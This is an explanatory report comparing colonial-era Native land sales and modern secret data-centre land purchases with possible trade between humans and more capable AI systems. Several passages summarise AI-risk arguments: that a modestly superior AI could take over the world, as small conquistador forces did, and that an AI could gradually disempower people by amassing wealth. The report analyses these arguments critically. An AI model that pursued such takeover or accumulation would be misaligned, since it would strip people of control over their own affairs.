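# Historical land sales between parties with unequal foresight, and what they suggest about trade between humans and AI

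## The comparison and where it comes from

Between the 1600s and the early 1900s, the Indigenous peoples of North America lost most of their land to European colonists and the states those colonists founded. War and theft account for part of the loss, but a great deal of land passed through sales and treaties. These exchanges were formally voluntary, meaning that both parties agreed under the rules in force, whatever pressure or ignorance lay behind the agreement. In many of them, the buyers seem to have known better than the sellers that more settlers would come, followed by surveyors, railways and rising prices. This report uses "unequal foresight" to mean that one party predicts the future value or consequences of what is for sale much better than the other.

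Since about 2020, a few writers on artificial intelligence have used colonial history to ask how people would fare in trade with AI systems more capable than themselves, or with other people whom such systems represent. A system that could forecast prices, inventions and human behaviour better than any person would have an advantage over a human seller, somewhat like the advantage that a buyer who knew settlers were coming had over a village that did not. The comparison has no literature of its own. It comes up in passing in essays, law articles and forum debates, and the people who make it are often thinking of conquest rather than sale.

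### Land, title and cession

When English colonists reached Jamestown in 1607, Native nations, the Indigenous political communities that held land and made treaties, already claimed every part of the continent. Property took many forms within their territories. In some nations families kept the same plots for generations, while other nations reassigned plots more often. Everyone shared the herds of bison and deer, but a fishing place or a beaver pond could belong to one family.

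A land sale could transfer ownership, jurisdiction, or both. Ownership is the right to use a piece of land and keep others off it, and jurisdiction is the power to make the law there. A Canadian who buys a house in Ohio owns the house, but Ohio law still applies there. Colonists who bought land from a Native nation often assumed they were getting both, and that the land had become colonial territory. The sellers could answer that they had taken in new neighbours, or had only granted a lease.

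Governments dealt with the confusion by taking over the buying. Under Britain's Royal Proclamation of 1763, only the Crown could purchase Native land, and only at a public meeting. The next year, chiefs from 24 nations agreed at Niagara to sell on those terms. The United States kept the rule in an act of 1790, which made any purchase from an Indian nation invalid without a public treaty made under federal authority.

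A cession is a transfer of territory by a Native nation to a government, usually by treaty. In a treaty of 1790, the Creek, a nation of the Southeast, gave up all claim to the land north and east of a line that ran by way of the Savannah, Oconee and Altamaha rivers. Nations that ceded land often received yearly payments in return, and some kept the right to use the land they had ceded. Cessions ranged from exchanges that both sides wanted to near robbery, with no sharp line between them. Congress ended treaty-making with Native nations in 1871, and later transfers were made by statute or presidential order.

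In 1823 the US Supreme Court defined what rights Native nations held in their land and who could buy them. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* two parties claimed the same land in Illinois. One traced its claim to purchases from Indian nations in 1773 and 1775, the other to a purchase from the federal government in 1818. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for the party that had bought from the government. He reasoned that Native nations were the rightful occupants and could use the land as they saw fit, but could not sell it to whomever they pleased. Lawyers call this right of occupancy Indian title, and only the federal government could buy or extinguish it. The government's exclusive right to buy if the holder ever sells is called preemption. The arrangement is roughly like owning a house that you may live in indefinitely but may sell to only one named person.

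### Who would own what an AI system buys

Suppose a farmer sells a field, and an AI system worked out the buyer's offer. If the system was bargaining for a neighbour, who gets the field and any profit from it, it is an AI representative, meaning that it acts for a person or firm that keeps the proceeds. If the system bought the field for itself, it is an AI counterparty. The farmer may get the same bad price either way. But if AI systems only represent people, the gains still go to people, though perhaps only a few, whereas AI counterparties could end up owning the property themselves.

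For now the AI counterparty is mostly hypothetical. US law does not recognise AI systems as persons with rights and duties, and four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have passed laws ruling this out, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Tennessee's law, the newest, dates from April 2026. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy summarises it as clarifying that "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, software or any type of machine.

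*H. B. No. 469*, a bill introduced in the Ohio General Assembly, would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including real estate and financial accounts. Any assets an AI system generated or managed would be attributed to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Under that rule, any AI that might otherwise be a counterparty would legally be an AI representative.

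Companies may offer a way around this. A corporation is a legal person and can own land, and AI Frontiers points out that the four state bans leave open whether software may run one. The Ohio bill would also bar AI systems from serving as directors or managers. Some legal scholars would let advanced AI systems hold property and make contracts directly.

Argentina came close to testing the corporate route. In May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill for "non-human corporations", which AI agents could run. These companies could hold assets and sign contracts without a human shareholder. Even the most autonomous version needed a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). By August the government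 had retreated further and would require such companies to include a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026).

The Argentine quarrel produced its own colonial comparison when Milei likened the plan to the Dutch East India Company, the trading corporation chartered in the 1600s. The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered that the company's most consequential act was to burn down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, after which it ruled the region as a private empire. *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), from Argentina's Office of the President, sets out Milei's objection that the Dutch state had given the company sovereign powers, so that it governed territory, used military force and concluded treaties. An AI company that a court can dissolve, and whose assets creditors can seize, has no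 such powers.

This is a fair objection, and it applies to the land cessions too. The main buyer of Native land was a government, which also commanded the army and appointed the judges. An AI firm that buys a field under ordinary property law would have neither power, as long as that law binds it.

### Conquerors, ants and land buyers

An early and much-discussed use of colonial history in the AI debate concerned conquest, not sales. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, described three campaigns. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down an empire of several million people within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized the emperor in an ambush. By 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had captured strategic ports around the Indian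 Ocean for Portugal.

Kokotajlo concludes from these cases that a small force can occasionally take over a large region even if its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its opponents', it starts out knowing little about the region, and its members are fighting each other. An AI system might therefore not need godlike powers to take over the world. Kokotajlo cautions that he is not a historian and that the cases may be suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

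Readers objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his chosen heir before Pizarro arrived, and a civil war over the succession followed. In Africa, where disease hurt the Europeans instead of helping them, they conquered little until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque got no help from disease, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed their emperor and fled the capital. It also struck Cortés's local allies. He added that if disease cut the defenders' strength by nine tenths, they would still have been a thousand times stronger than the invaders, instead of ten thousand times.

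That last calculation is the weak one. One critic replied that a society that loses so many people can also lose its chain of command, and then its strength falls by far more than its population. Kokotajlo added a caveat about "times of chaos and disruption", but withdrew it after reading several histories. Another reader quoted a military historian who put the armies of the Americas thousands of years behind those of the Old World in military technology. If that is right, the American cases show what a very large advantage can do, and lend little support to a thesis about small ones.

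The choice of cases also raised doubts. Kokotajlo denied picking only winners. He argued that three such conquerors from one corner of Europe within a few decades could hardly be a coincidence, and that no comparable failures were missing from the list because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He had also guessed from Cortés and Pizarro that a third case must exist, and found Albuquerque that same morning. This tested his idea to some extent, but a search for another success would not turn up the expeditions that failed.

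Kokotajlo later offered a counterexample himself. Japan in the 1850s faced Americans with much better weapons, yet it stayed independent and modernised. He attributed this partly to information, since the Dutch had warned the Japanese government that Commodore Perry's fleet was coming. This is a single case, and he did not rely on it heavily, but it may be the most useful part of the exchange for the question of foresight, because Japan had a large disadvantage in technology but only a small one in knowledge.

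Another part of the debate starts from the hope that powerful AI systems would rather trade with people than fight them. The usual reply is that humans do not trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) thought this reply got the reason wrong. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as clearing pipes or cleaning the outsides of tall buildings. She estimated that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. Based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, such a colony could carry off about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Nobody can take this work by force, since killing the ants yields only dirt and a few mouthfuls of food. Humans do not hire ants because they cannot tell the ants what work they want done or what they would pay, and because an ant may not have the memory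 to keep a promise. AI systems and people do not face this obstacle because they can talk to each other.

Grace concedes that one difference counts against her argument. Ants can do many things that humans cannot, while AI systems may one day do everything that people can. The argument is also weaker for land than for labor. A stronger party gains by paying for work because work needs a living and more or less willing worker, but land is just as fertile after its owner has gone, so the stronger party has less reason to pay for it.

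Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, stated the hope for trade more generally, arguing that an AI system might do what a person wants because the two have struck a bargain, even if it doesn't share the person's values. Such a system could grow rich legally and would have little reason to seize anything. In a forum debate about this kind of argument, one commenter offered the European settlement of the Americas as the best counterexample. European industry was so productive that settlers could pay for huge areas legally with a few of its wares, yet in many cases they seized the land by force instead. The commenter added that bargaining may have been harder then than it would be with AI systems that share a language with humans.

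The history is more complicated than the comment suggests. By 1790 the new United States, short of money and without a standing army, had concluded that buying Native land was cheaper than seizing it. Its preference for buying land weakened as the country grew stronger.

### Three claims

These arguments conflate claims that need different evidence. One is that stronger parties take by force what they could have bought, and Kokotajlo's conquerors are the usual example. Another is that trade protects the weaker party, because the stronger party gains more by trading with a partner who still has something to offer than by robbing them. Grace and Barnett give reasons to believe this.

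The land sales bear most directly on the claim that trade itself can disempower the weaker party. Disempowerment here means a lasting loss of the ability to shape what happens to oneself or one's group, whether or not living standards fall. A nation might sell a valley at a price its leaders think fair, live better for ten years, and discover after a dozen such sales that it has too little land left to refuse the next one. This can happen even if both sides keep every promise. AI Frontiers lists a modern version among the risks of AI personhood. A highly capable system could use ordinary rights to own and contract to accumulate wealth and political power to everyone else's detriment, though a system that powerful might manage it without legal status. Some AI researchers write of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence without any seizure of power.

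Conquests cannot show whether sellers lose out even when buyers keep to the rules. Many cessions cannot show this cleanly either, because they were negotiated under threat of war or after squatters had already moved in. For each land sale, we therefore have to ask how much of the seller's loss came from the bargain and how much from the military force behind it. Within the bargain, we also have to separate the effect of the buyer's better foresight from the effect of the seller having nobody else to sell to.

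## How an exchange can be voluntary and still very unequal

People who agree to sell normally expect to end up better off than if they had refused. They may be wrong, or they may be right and still get very little, because the alternative to selling is bad or because nearly all of the gain goes to the buyer. Four kinds of inequality between buyer and seller produce these results. They often occur together but need different remedies.

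### Four inequalities

Suppose a man owns an orchard outside a town, and someone offers to buy it. Both read the same newspapers, but only the buyer works out that the town will spread towards the orchard within ten years, so the two have unequal foresight. If instead the buyer has seen a railway company's map that already marks a station beside the orchard, and the owner hasn't, they have unequal present information. Showing the owner the map would fix this. Sharing documents does less for unequal foresight, because the buyer could hand over every page and still draw better conclusions.

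The two parties may also have unequal fallbacks, meaning what each still has if they make no deal. An owner whose mortgage falls due on Friday may sell cheaply to a buyer with five other orchards to choose from, even if he knows exactly what the land will be worth. The threat of force also weakens a fallback. Suppose an orchard is worth 100 to its owner, but he believes there is a four in five chance that armed neighbours will take it for nothing if he refuses to sell. Refusing is then worth only 20 to him on average, so he will accept 30. That is 10 more than he expects from refusing, but 70 less than the orchard would be worth to him if he could keep it in peace.

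Finally, one party may not understand what is for sale, in which case even an accurate forecast of land prices is of little use to him. The owner may think he has sold this year's apples when the deed transfers the trees and the ground. Similarly, the legal historian Stuart Banner recounts in *Conquest by Contract* (2000) that some early British buyers in New Zealand failed to explain what a sale meant. Maori sellers were left believing that they had transferred only the right to use the land in specific ways. European-style land sales were also new to Native communities in North America, and settlers exploited the resulting doubt about who had the authority to sign, according to Central Michigan University's *A Brief History of Land Transfers Between American Indians*.

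### Between conquest and contract

A sale can be more or less free, depending on how bad the seller's alternatives are. Banner builds his history of American land, *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), on this idea. He argues that nobody can sort the transfers into voluntary and involuntary ones, because people always act under constraints and there is no point at which constraints make an action involuntary. He compares the sellers to workers, who need money for food and can choose only among the jobs within commuting distance. He sees "a large middle ground" between conquest and contract, and thinks the interesting question about a sale is where in that ground it fell.

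Early colonists were too weak to dispossess their Native neighbours, and England and France were competing for Native allies. The sellers also wanted alliances, along with manufactured goods that only settlers could provide, and after the epidemics many nations had more land than they could use. By the 1760s, one colonial land dealer complained that Indians had become so shrewd that it was hard to buy from them without overpaying. Independence then gave power to governments whose voters wanted the land. In Banner's account, as the colonists grew stronger, they became more able to shape the law to get more sales, of larger tracts, at lower prices.

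In the London Review of Books (2006), the historian Eric Foner argued that Banner's book played down force. Banner writes that much more land changed hands by purchase than by conquest, but gives no figures. Foner points to the Battle of Fallen Timbers in 1794, after which the defeated nations ceded most of Ohio for a fee, and to the treaty that Andrew Jackson imposed on the Creeks after the war of 1814. He regards such treaties as a form of conquest. Another reviewer, James Oberly (2006), also wanted a table showing how much land was acquired in each way. Banner concedes that the records are biased towards purchases, because a purchase produced a document and other ways of occupying land did not.

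These objections concern where the sales fell within the range, and do little to weaken the idea that there was a range. But a nation that signed a treaty the year after losing a battle might have accepted the same price even with perfect knowledge of the future, so poor foresight may not explain its loss.

Banner's work on New Zealand gives another reason to think that ignorance doesn't fully explain unequal sales. The Maori owned over 60 million acres in 1800 and 7 million in 1911. The colonial government confiscated a few million of the acres they lost and the British bought the rest, yet the sellers ended the century about as poor as peoples whose land the British had seized. Banner argues that the Maori would still have been much poorer even if they had been perfectly informed and the buyers had always been honest. The government kept changing the rules on who could buy, who could sell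 and who paid the costs of the market, which lowered the prices sellers received.

### One price, two cases

A seller who gets a small share of the gain from a sale is still better off than before, unlike one who sells at a loss. The lowest price a seller would accept is the seller's reservation price, and the highest price a buyer would pay is the buyer's. The difference between these prices is the surplus, which the agreed price divides between them. Suppose a seller who uses a tract for grazing values it at 100, a buyer values it at 10,000, and they agree on 150.

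In one version, only the buyer can create the extra value, perhaps because nobody else knows how to build a mill there. The surplus is 9,900, of which the seller gets 50 and the buyer 9,850. The seller gets only about half a percent of the surplus but is still better off, because without this buyer the tract would have remained worth 100.

Now suppose a railway is coming, and the land will be worth 10,000 to whoever holds it when the line opens. The seller hasn't heard of the railway, so he still thinks he has gained 50. He has actually given up 10,000 for 150, which leaves him 9,850 worse off. The buyer has gained the same amount, so the sale has created no value.

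In the mill case, a price of 5,050 would split the surplus evenly, and each side would gain 4,950. The seller might naturally ask for that price, but the outcome also depends on skill, patience and who else is bidding. In the railway case, the same price would still cost him 4,950. If he had known about the railway, he would not have accepted less than 10,000, which is also the most the buyer would pay. There is no surplus to split, and 10,000 is the only price at which neither party loses.

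A lot of land probably falls between these cases. A railway may raise the value of a field for anyone who owns it, but a buyer with credit and a secure title can profit more from the rise than a seller with neither. If the seller could have got 4,000 by holding on, his reservation price should have been 4,000. An even split of the remaining 6,000 would put the price at 7,000, and selling at 150 leaves him 3,850 worse off than if he had held on. Much of the argument over famous bargains, such as Manhattan, is about what the sellers could have got by waiting.

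Mistakes about land are also hard to undo. A farmer who sells his wheat too cheaply can ask for more next year, but someone who sells a field for 150 and then hears about the railway would need 10,000 to buy it back. He should therefore take even a small chance of a large rise seriously. If the probability of the railway is *p*, and the land will otherwise stay at 100, then keeping it is worth 100 + 9,900*p* on average. This exceeds 150 once *p* is just over half a percent, so unless he urgently needs money, he should sell only if he is about 99.5 percent sure that the land will not rise. Keeping the land also lets him wait for better information and sell later.

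### What a seller can learn from an offer

Even a seller who cannot forecast anything can notice that somebody wants his land. A buyer who offers 150 presumably thinks the land is worth more than 150, so the offer is evidence about its value. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey took this reasoning to its limit in their 1982 paper, *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, with a result known as the no-trade theorem.

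Milgrom and Stokey proved that, under certain assumptions, private news gives rational traders no reason to trade with one another. The traders start out with nothing left to gain from ordinary exchange, because each thing already belongs to whoever has most use for it. None of them enjoys risk for its own sake, and they agree beforehand on how likely the various futures are and how to interpret evidence. Everyone's willingness to trade is also common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. If there were a trade that all of them wanted after some received private news, they could have agreed in advance to make it whenever such news arrived. They would then have had something to gain at the start, which contradicts the first assumption.

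In the railway case, the land will be worth either 100 or 10,000, and the same to both parties. A buyer who has learned that no railway is coming will not offer 150, so an offer of 150 shows that the railway is coming, and the seller should refuse it. An offer of 500 or 5,000 shows the same thing. The seller should hold out for 10,000, at which point the buyer has no reason to buy.

The first assumption fails in the mill case because the buyer has a better use for the land, so the sale can produce an ordinary gain. An honest buyer might then offer 150. This is a serious problem for a wary seller, because a buyer who has seen the railway map can make the same offer and always claim to want the land for a mill.

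The assumption that buyer and seller share expectations is also doubtful. A seller can infer from an offer that his land might be worth 10,000 only if he has considered that land could ever be worth that much. If the highest price he has heard of is 200, an offer of 150 sounds generous. He may also need the money too badly to wait.

People often miss the inference even when they have all the numbers. In an experiment that William Samuelson and Max Bazerman published in 1985, participants bid for a company whose value only its owner knew. Its value to the owner was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and it was worth 50% more to the bidder. An owner who accepts a bid of 60 must have a company worth 60 or less to them, so on average it is worth 30 to the owner and 45 to the bidder. The bidder therefore loses, on average, a quarter of any accepted bid, yet most participants bid between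 50 and 75. Here the buyer was the less informed party, but made the same mistake of not asking why the other side was willing to trade.

### Whether the informed party must speak

Sellers would not need to infer so much from an offer if buyers had to say what they knew. People have long disagreed about whether one party to a trade must tell the other what it knows. In *De Officiis*, a treatise on duty from 44 BC, Cicero describes a merchant who brings grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine, knowing that more grain ships are on their way. Cicero asks whether the merchant may keep quiet and sell at the famine price.

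Cicero presents a disagreement between two Stoic philosophers. Diogenes of Babylon held that a seller must declare any defects the law requires him to, and may otherwise get the best price he can without deceit. His pupil Antipater thought that the merchant owed the Rhodians everything he knew, because people have a duty to look after one another's interests. Cicero decides that the merchant should speak. He says that silence becomes concealment when you keep people ignorant, for your own profit, of something they have an interest in knowing.

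In most land cases the buyer knows more than the seller, as was true in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). On 18 February 1815, a merchant named Organ bought 111 hogsheads of tobacco in New Orleans from the firm of Laidlaw & Co. A British blockade had depressed the price, but Organ had private news that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. According to LexPlug's study guide *Laidlaw v. Organ*, he knew only hours before the public did. The price jumped when the news got out, and Laidlaw took the tobacco back.

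John Marshall, who would write *Johnson v. M'Intosh* six years later, held that Organ had no duty to share the news. Marshall wrote that such a duty would be hard to keep within limits where both parties had equal access to the means of learning the news. But neither party could say anything "tending to impose upon the other". The seller had asked Organ whether there was any news that might raise the price, so the Court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had misled him.

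In 1978 Anthony Kronman, a law professor, made an economic case for letting people stay silent about what they know when they bargain. Useful information can be expensive to produce, and nobody will pay to survey a mountain if he must tell the owner about any copper he finds before making an offer. Kronman therefore wanted the law to let people profit from knowledge they had deliberately spent money to acquire. He saw less reason to protect knowledge they came across by accident, since they would have had it anyway.

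The economist Jack Hirshleifer had already pointed out in 1971 that some costly information is not worth producing. He distinguished discovery, which reveals something that would have stayed hidden, from foreknowledge of something that everyone will soon learn. Foreknowledge can enrich the person who has it without producing anything. Suppose the buyer in the railway case spends 1,000 to learn the route a month early, and the route itself stays the same. She ends up 8,850 ahead and the seller 9,850 behind, so together they are 1,000 poorer than if she had not bought the information.

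Kronman's argument is therefore much stronger for copper than for railways. It still has some force for railways, since someone who knows the route early might have a warehouse ready there for the first train. But a few hours' warning of a peace treaty allows very little useful preparation, and it is hard to see who besides Organ gained from his silence. American courts still seldom require a buyer to reveal what he knows about a property's value, though they can refuse to enforce an unconscionable price.

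### Farmland at Port Washington

We can apply these distinctions to real prices in a recent Wisconsin case. In spring 2024, a commercial broker began offering landowners north of Port Washington, a city of 13,000 on Lake Michigan, about $42,000 an acre, plus something for buildings. Farmland in the area usually sold for $8,000 to $10,000 an acre, according to BizTimes Milwaukee's *Unnamed buyer trying to acquire hundreds of acres*. The broker would not name the buyer, and owners who agreed to sell had to sign nondisclosure agreements, as Schanen reported in *Land buy-up sparks fear in Town of Port*. The owners had heard that the land was for a microchip factory.

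The chip maker dropped out that autumn, and the broker looked for another buyer for the roughly 2,000 acres he already had under contract. A developer called Cloverleaf Infrastructure then proposed a data centre. The public learned only in June 2025 that the buyer would be Vantage Data Centers, and later still that the eventual users would be Oracle and OpenAI, according to Ziehm's *How a $15B data center campus ended up in Port*. Vantage's name was public by the time it completed its purchases, but not when many owners signed, and the buyer had probably not even been settled at that point. Vantage is a human firm that was buying land to run computers on, and the sellers were dealing with a human broker.

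Paul Krauska, who had a house and a storage business on five acres, got the most striking price. In 2024 he turned down $42,000 an acre, or $210,000 before any allowance for buildings, and called the offer insulting. A year later Vantage paid him $2.6 million, as Ziehm reported in *Data center land buy-up tops 980 acres for $53.9M*. The second figure includes the buildings, but they can hardly account for all of the difference.

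Curtiss Smith, a crane operator, negotiated alone and sold four acres for $895,000, about three and a half times their fair market value. He told Wisconsin Watch (2026) that he appreciated the money, but that after hearing what others had got, he wondered why he had signed so early. Ryan Nowak got $1.75 million for 65 acres, over $1.3 million more than their market value. He used the money to buy a nicer house on an acre and a half, but he regrets selling. Before he hired a lawyer, he had signed papers that he said stopped him from discussing offers with his neighbours.

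Unequal foresight doesn't explain much here, because the people assembling the land expected a chip factory and were wrong. The sellers also understood what signing a deed meant. The large inequality was in information about the present, since the sellers didn't know who was buying or what their neighbours were getting. Owners could refuse, and some did, but refusing might leave them living next to an enormous construction site. The broker told Krauska that the buyer would build a berm around his land and let his wife choose the trees. Krauska feared that the authorities would eventually take the property by eminent domain, the power to force a sale for public use.

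For the sellers as a group, the deal resembled the mill case. No farmer could have turned five acres into a data centre, and the extra value came from combining hundreds of acres with a power supply and a city willing to annex the land. As neighbours signed, each remaining owner's position came to resemble the railway case, because anyone who still held a few acres inside the site could sell them for many times the first offer. Nobody outside Vantage knows the most it would have paid, so the sellers' share of the surplus is unknown. Wisconsin Watch counted at least $125 million in land purchases, less than one percent of the project's announced cost of $15 billion, which suggests that Vantage could have paid a good deal more.

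Cicero would presumably have said that the broker should tell the sellers what he knew. Under *Laidlaw* his silence looks lawful, since a chip maker really was considering the site and no seller has reported being lied to. But Marshall's reasoning assumed that both sides could have found out the facts, and a farmer had no way to learn the client's name, which the broker would not disclose.

Kronman's defence fits the secrecy about the project fairly well. Finding a site costs money, and a buyer who announces its plans may be unable to afford the last parcels. According to Quartz (2026), Walt Disney's company bought 27,443 acres in Florida through dummy corporations in the 1960s at an average of $182 an acre, and prices nearby rose more than 1,000 percent after its name came out. If the company had been fully open about the purchase, it might not have been able to build the park.

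The secrecy about prices is harder to defend. A campaigner quoted by Ambrook, a farming publication, said companies use nondisclosure agreements so that sellers won't learn that the next project is paying double. An agreement that keeps Nowak from comparing offers with the farmer across the road doesn't help anyone find copper or bring a power line to the site. Unless open prices would have stopped the project, the agreement only moves money from sellers to the buyer, which is Hirshleifer's complaint. In March 2026 Microsoft gave up nondisclosure agreements with local governments for its data centres, but kept them for buying land from private owners.

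## Foresight or hindsight: Manhattan and the frontier speculators

A buyer who pays little for land that later becomes valuable may have foreseen that it would, or may have been lucky. Readers who know how the land turned out can easily assume the buyer knew too. There is very little evidence about the Manhattan sale, even though the sale is the usual example of a buyer outwitting a seller.

### One sentence in a letter

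On 5 November 1626 Pieter Schaghen, a Dutch official, relayed news brought by ship from New Netherland that the colonists had bought "the Island Manhattes" from the Indians for the value of 60 guilders (New York State Library, *Translation of Pieter Schaghen's 1626 letter*). Schaghen had never been there, as Live Science's *Was Manhattan sold for 24 dollars* points out, and he overstated the island's size by more than half.

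No deed for the sale of Manhattan survives, so nobody knows who the sellers were, what goods they received or on what day they agreed. The popular joke that the Dutch paid the wrong Indians is unsupported for the same reason. In *Imagination Aided by the Painter's Brush*, McErleane traces the joke to a 1959 article.

The $24 price dates from 1844, when the historian E. B. O'Callaghan printed the letter in an Albany journal and converted its 60 guilders into dollars. The painter William Ranney added the beads in an 1853 picture of the sale, and Francis (2010), in *The Beads That Did Not Buy Manhattan Island*, found no document that mentions them. Newspapers ran the story under headings like "Cheap!", while New York's old Dutch families promoted it as proof that an honest bargain had founded their city. Both saw the sale in light of the city that had since grown up there.

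The buyers of 1626 gave little sign of foreseeing that city. The Dutch West India Company, which ran the colony, considered it less important than Brazil or the Caribbean. Its settlers had already tried three other places. One flooded, they abandoned another, and the third was too small for pasture. The company mainly wanted furs. The ship that brought news of the purchase also carried 7,246 beaver skins, which the New Amsterdam History Center (2023) estimates were worth 50,000 to 60,000 guilders, or 800 to 1,000 times the price of the island. England seized the colony in 1664. In the peace treaty three years later, the Dutch let England keep it and held on to Suriname and a tiny nutmeg island in Indonesia, as Blakemore (2024) recounts in *Was Manhattan really sold to the Dutch for just $24?*.

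The Dutch did have a more modest advantage in foresight, because they knew that more ships were coming. Around 1760, elders whose people had once lived near the harbour told the missionary John Heckewelder how they had lost the land. By their account, the Dutch first asked for a little ground to grow herbs for their broth, then asked "from time to time" for more, until the Indians believed that the Dutch would soon want the whole country. Some historians doubt this tradition, though Francis thinks it may be more factual than they have assumed. If it is right, the sellers misjudged how many settlers would follow over the next few decades, and a buyer could profit from that mistake without predicting Wall Street. When the letter went on display in 2024, Lenape leaders asked in a statement "who could have known" what those 60 guilders would bring (quoted in Fine Books Magazine, 2024).

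### What a forecast was worth

People have used compound interest to defend the price paid for Manhattan since at least 1901, when a school history worked out what $24 would have earned at 6 percent. A sum *P* left for *n* years at interest rate *r* grows to *P*(1 + *r*)ⁿ. Over the 400 years to 2026, $24 becomes about $3.3 million at 3 percent and about $318 billion at 6 percent, nearly 100,000 times as much.

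Whether the sale was a bad deal for the sellers therefore depends almost entirely on the rate of return assumed for the 24 dollars. Barr, Smith and Kulkarni (2018), in *What's Manhattan worth?*, estimate that the island's developable land was worth $1.74 trillion in 2014, a return of about 6.4 percent a year since the Dutch settled there. The sellers look badly cheated at an assumed 3 percent, but shrewd at 7 percent. University of Puget Sound's *The Eighth Wonder of the World* (2019) assumes 7.2 percent, which turns the 24 dollars into about $24 trillion by 2026, and concludes that the sale "was not such a bad one".

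This is a poor defence of the price. The sellers probably received cloth and tools, and had no bank to pay them interest. No single interest rate fits four centuries either. Schmelzing, in *Eight centuries of global real interest rates*, finds that rates after inflation have trended down since the late Middle Ages by 0.006 to 0.016 percentage points a year, or 2.4 to 6.4 points over 400 years. The comparison also assumes that all the interest on the 24 dollars was reinvested, but ignores the crops and rents that the island's owners received over the same period.

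The same arithmetic is more useful run backwards. A buyer in 1626 who knew for certain that the land would be worth $1.74 trillion in 2014, and cared only about that final sum, should have paid at most about $18 million for the island at 3 percent interest, $264 at 6 percent, and 19 cents at 8 percent. Even a perfect forecast of the distant future was worth almost nothing to this company, which could make a 900 percent profit on furs, while knowing what would happen in the next ten or twenty years was worth far more.

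### What the sellers thought they were granting

The price is also hard to judge without knowing what the Dutch were paying for. The historian Paul Otto thinks the Lenape probably meant to share the island with the Dutch or rent it to them, according to Blakemore. Mary Kathryn Nagle, a Cherokee playwright and lawyer, goes further in Native News Online's *Dispelling the myth of Manhattan*. She says the sale could not have happened, because the Lenape had no concept of land ownership and the Dutch dealt with men, while Lenape women made the big decisions. The second reason is hard to check, since no record identifies the people who dealt with the Dutch.

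The first reason is too strong, at least if New England is a guide. In *Bounding the Land*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Changes in the Land*, the historian William Cronon describes villages there that knew their boundaries exactly and sometimes transferred small pieces of ground to one another. They transferred only a right to use the land for planting, hunting or gathering. The user could not stop others from crossing it or picking berries on it, and the right ended when that use stopped.

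Roger Williams, the founder of Rhode Island, understood that permission to use land was different from a purchase. John Winthrop, the governor of Massachusetts, believed that Williams had bought two islands from Miantonomo, a leader of the Narragansett. Williams replied that he had permission to graze hogs there, but that a thousand fathoms of wampum, the shell beads that both peoples prized, would not have bought either island. Miantonomo had demanded nothing, and what Williams gave him was a gift. Williams admitted that he still called the arrangement a sale "for better assurance and form", so a later reader who had only the paperwork would have counted it as a purchase.

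Something similar seems to have happened at Concord, Massachusetts, in 1636. Leavenworth (1999), in *The Best Title That Indians Can Claime*, quotes four old men who described the sale half a century later. After the sellers received hatchets, hoes, knives and cloth, an English trader pointed in the four directions and declared that his party had bought three miles each way. The sellers said they were satisfied and told the English they were welcome. The buyers thought they now owned 36 square miles. Leavenworth doubts that the sellers knew what an English mile was, and thinks they took the goods as part of a greeting ritual.

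He also argues that this confusion lasted no more than a few years. His evidence is that deeds soon contained terms that only a seller who expected to lose the land would want. In 1646 a leader in Maine sold a fishing weir but kept a permanent right to as many small fish as he needed for eating and planting. In 1681 Sarah Onnamug sold 65 acres for £60, a third of it payable in corn at a fixed price per bushel. In 1686 the people of one Native town gave an Englishman a strip of land in exchange for his rights to cut wood and graze cattle throughout the town. These sellers understood what a deed did, but others may not have, since the National Humanities Center describes deeds in incomprehensible legal language and petitions from Native leaders against them.

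Sellers who understood the deed could still misjudge the future. A right to hunt on sold land is valuable only while there is game on it. According to Leavenworth, some unscrupulous buyers used their knowledge of how Indians valued land to persuade sellers they had little to lose. Unlike the sellers, the English had seen a settled farming county. This is a clearer case of unequal foresight than Manhattan, and it required looking ahead perhaps twenty years.

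### Why a kettle could be worth more than a field

The sellers also had good reasons to want what the buyers offered. The goods paid for Manhattan are unknown, but Francis found a copy of the list for nearby Staten Island, which seven named leaders sold in August 1626. They received cloth, kettles, axes, hoes, wampum, awls, Jew's harps and other wares. Douglas, in *The Manhattan Deal*, calls such goods the latest in practical Dutch technology. The sellers could not make the metal ones themselves.

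A seller who accepted an awl was also buying equipment for a profitable business. People around New York harbour made wampum by drilling shells, and a steel point worked much faster than a stone one. Inland nations would trade furs for the wampum.

Land, meanwhile, had become less valuable to many of the people who held it. Epidemics between 1616 and 1634 killed up to 90 or 95 percent of the people on the lower Merrimack River in New England. A village that had lost nine people in ten had more fields than it could plant, so it would value labour-saving tools highly and extra land very little. It was also in danger from neighbours whom the disease had spared, and English settlers with guns could help defend an exposed border. A seller in this position might have been willing to accept as little as a few kettles for land.

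Prices later rose. When the Munsee signed a final deed for Staten Island in 1670, they received more than 100,000 wampum beads and large amounts of clothing, tools, weapons and ammunition. The buyers also promised to acknowledge the deed every year as an act of friendship, which suggests that the sellers still saw a sale as part of a continuing relationship.

### The Walking Purchase

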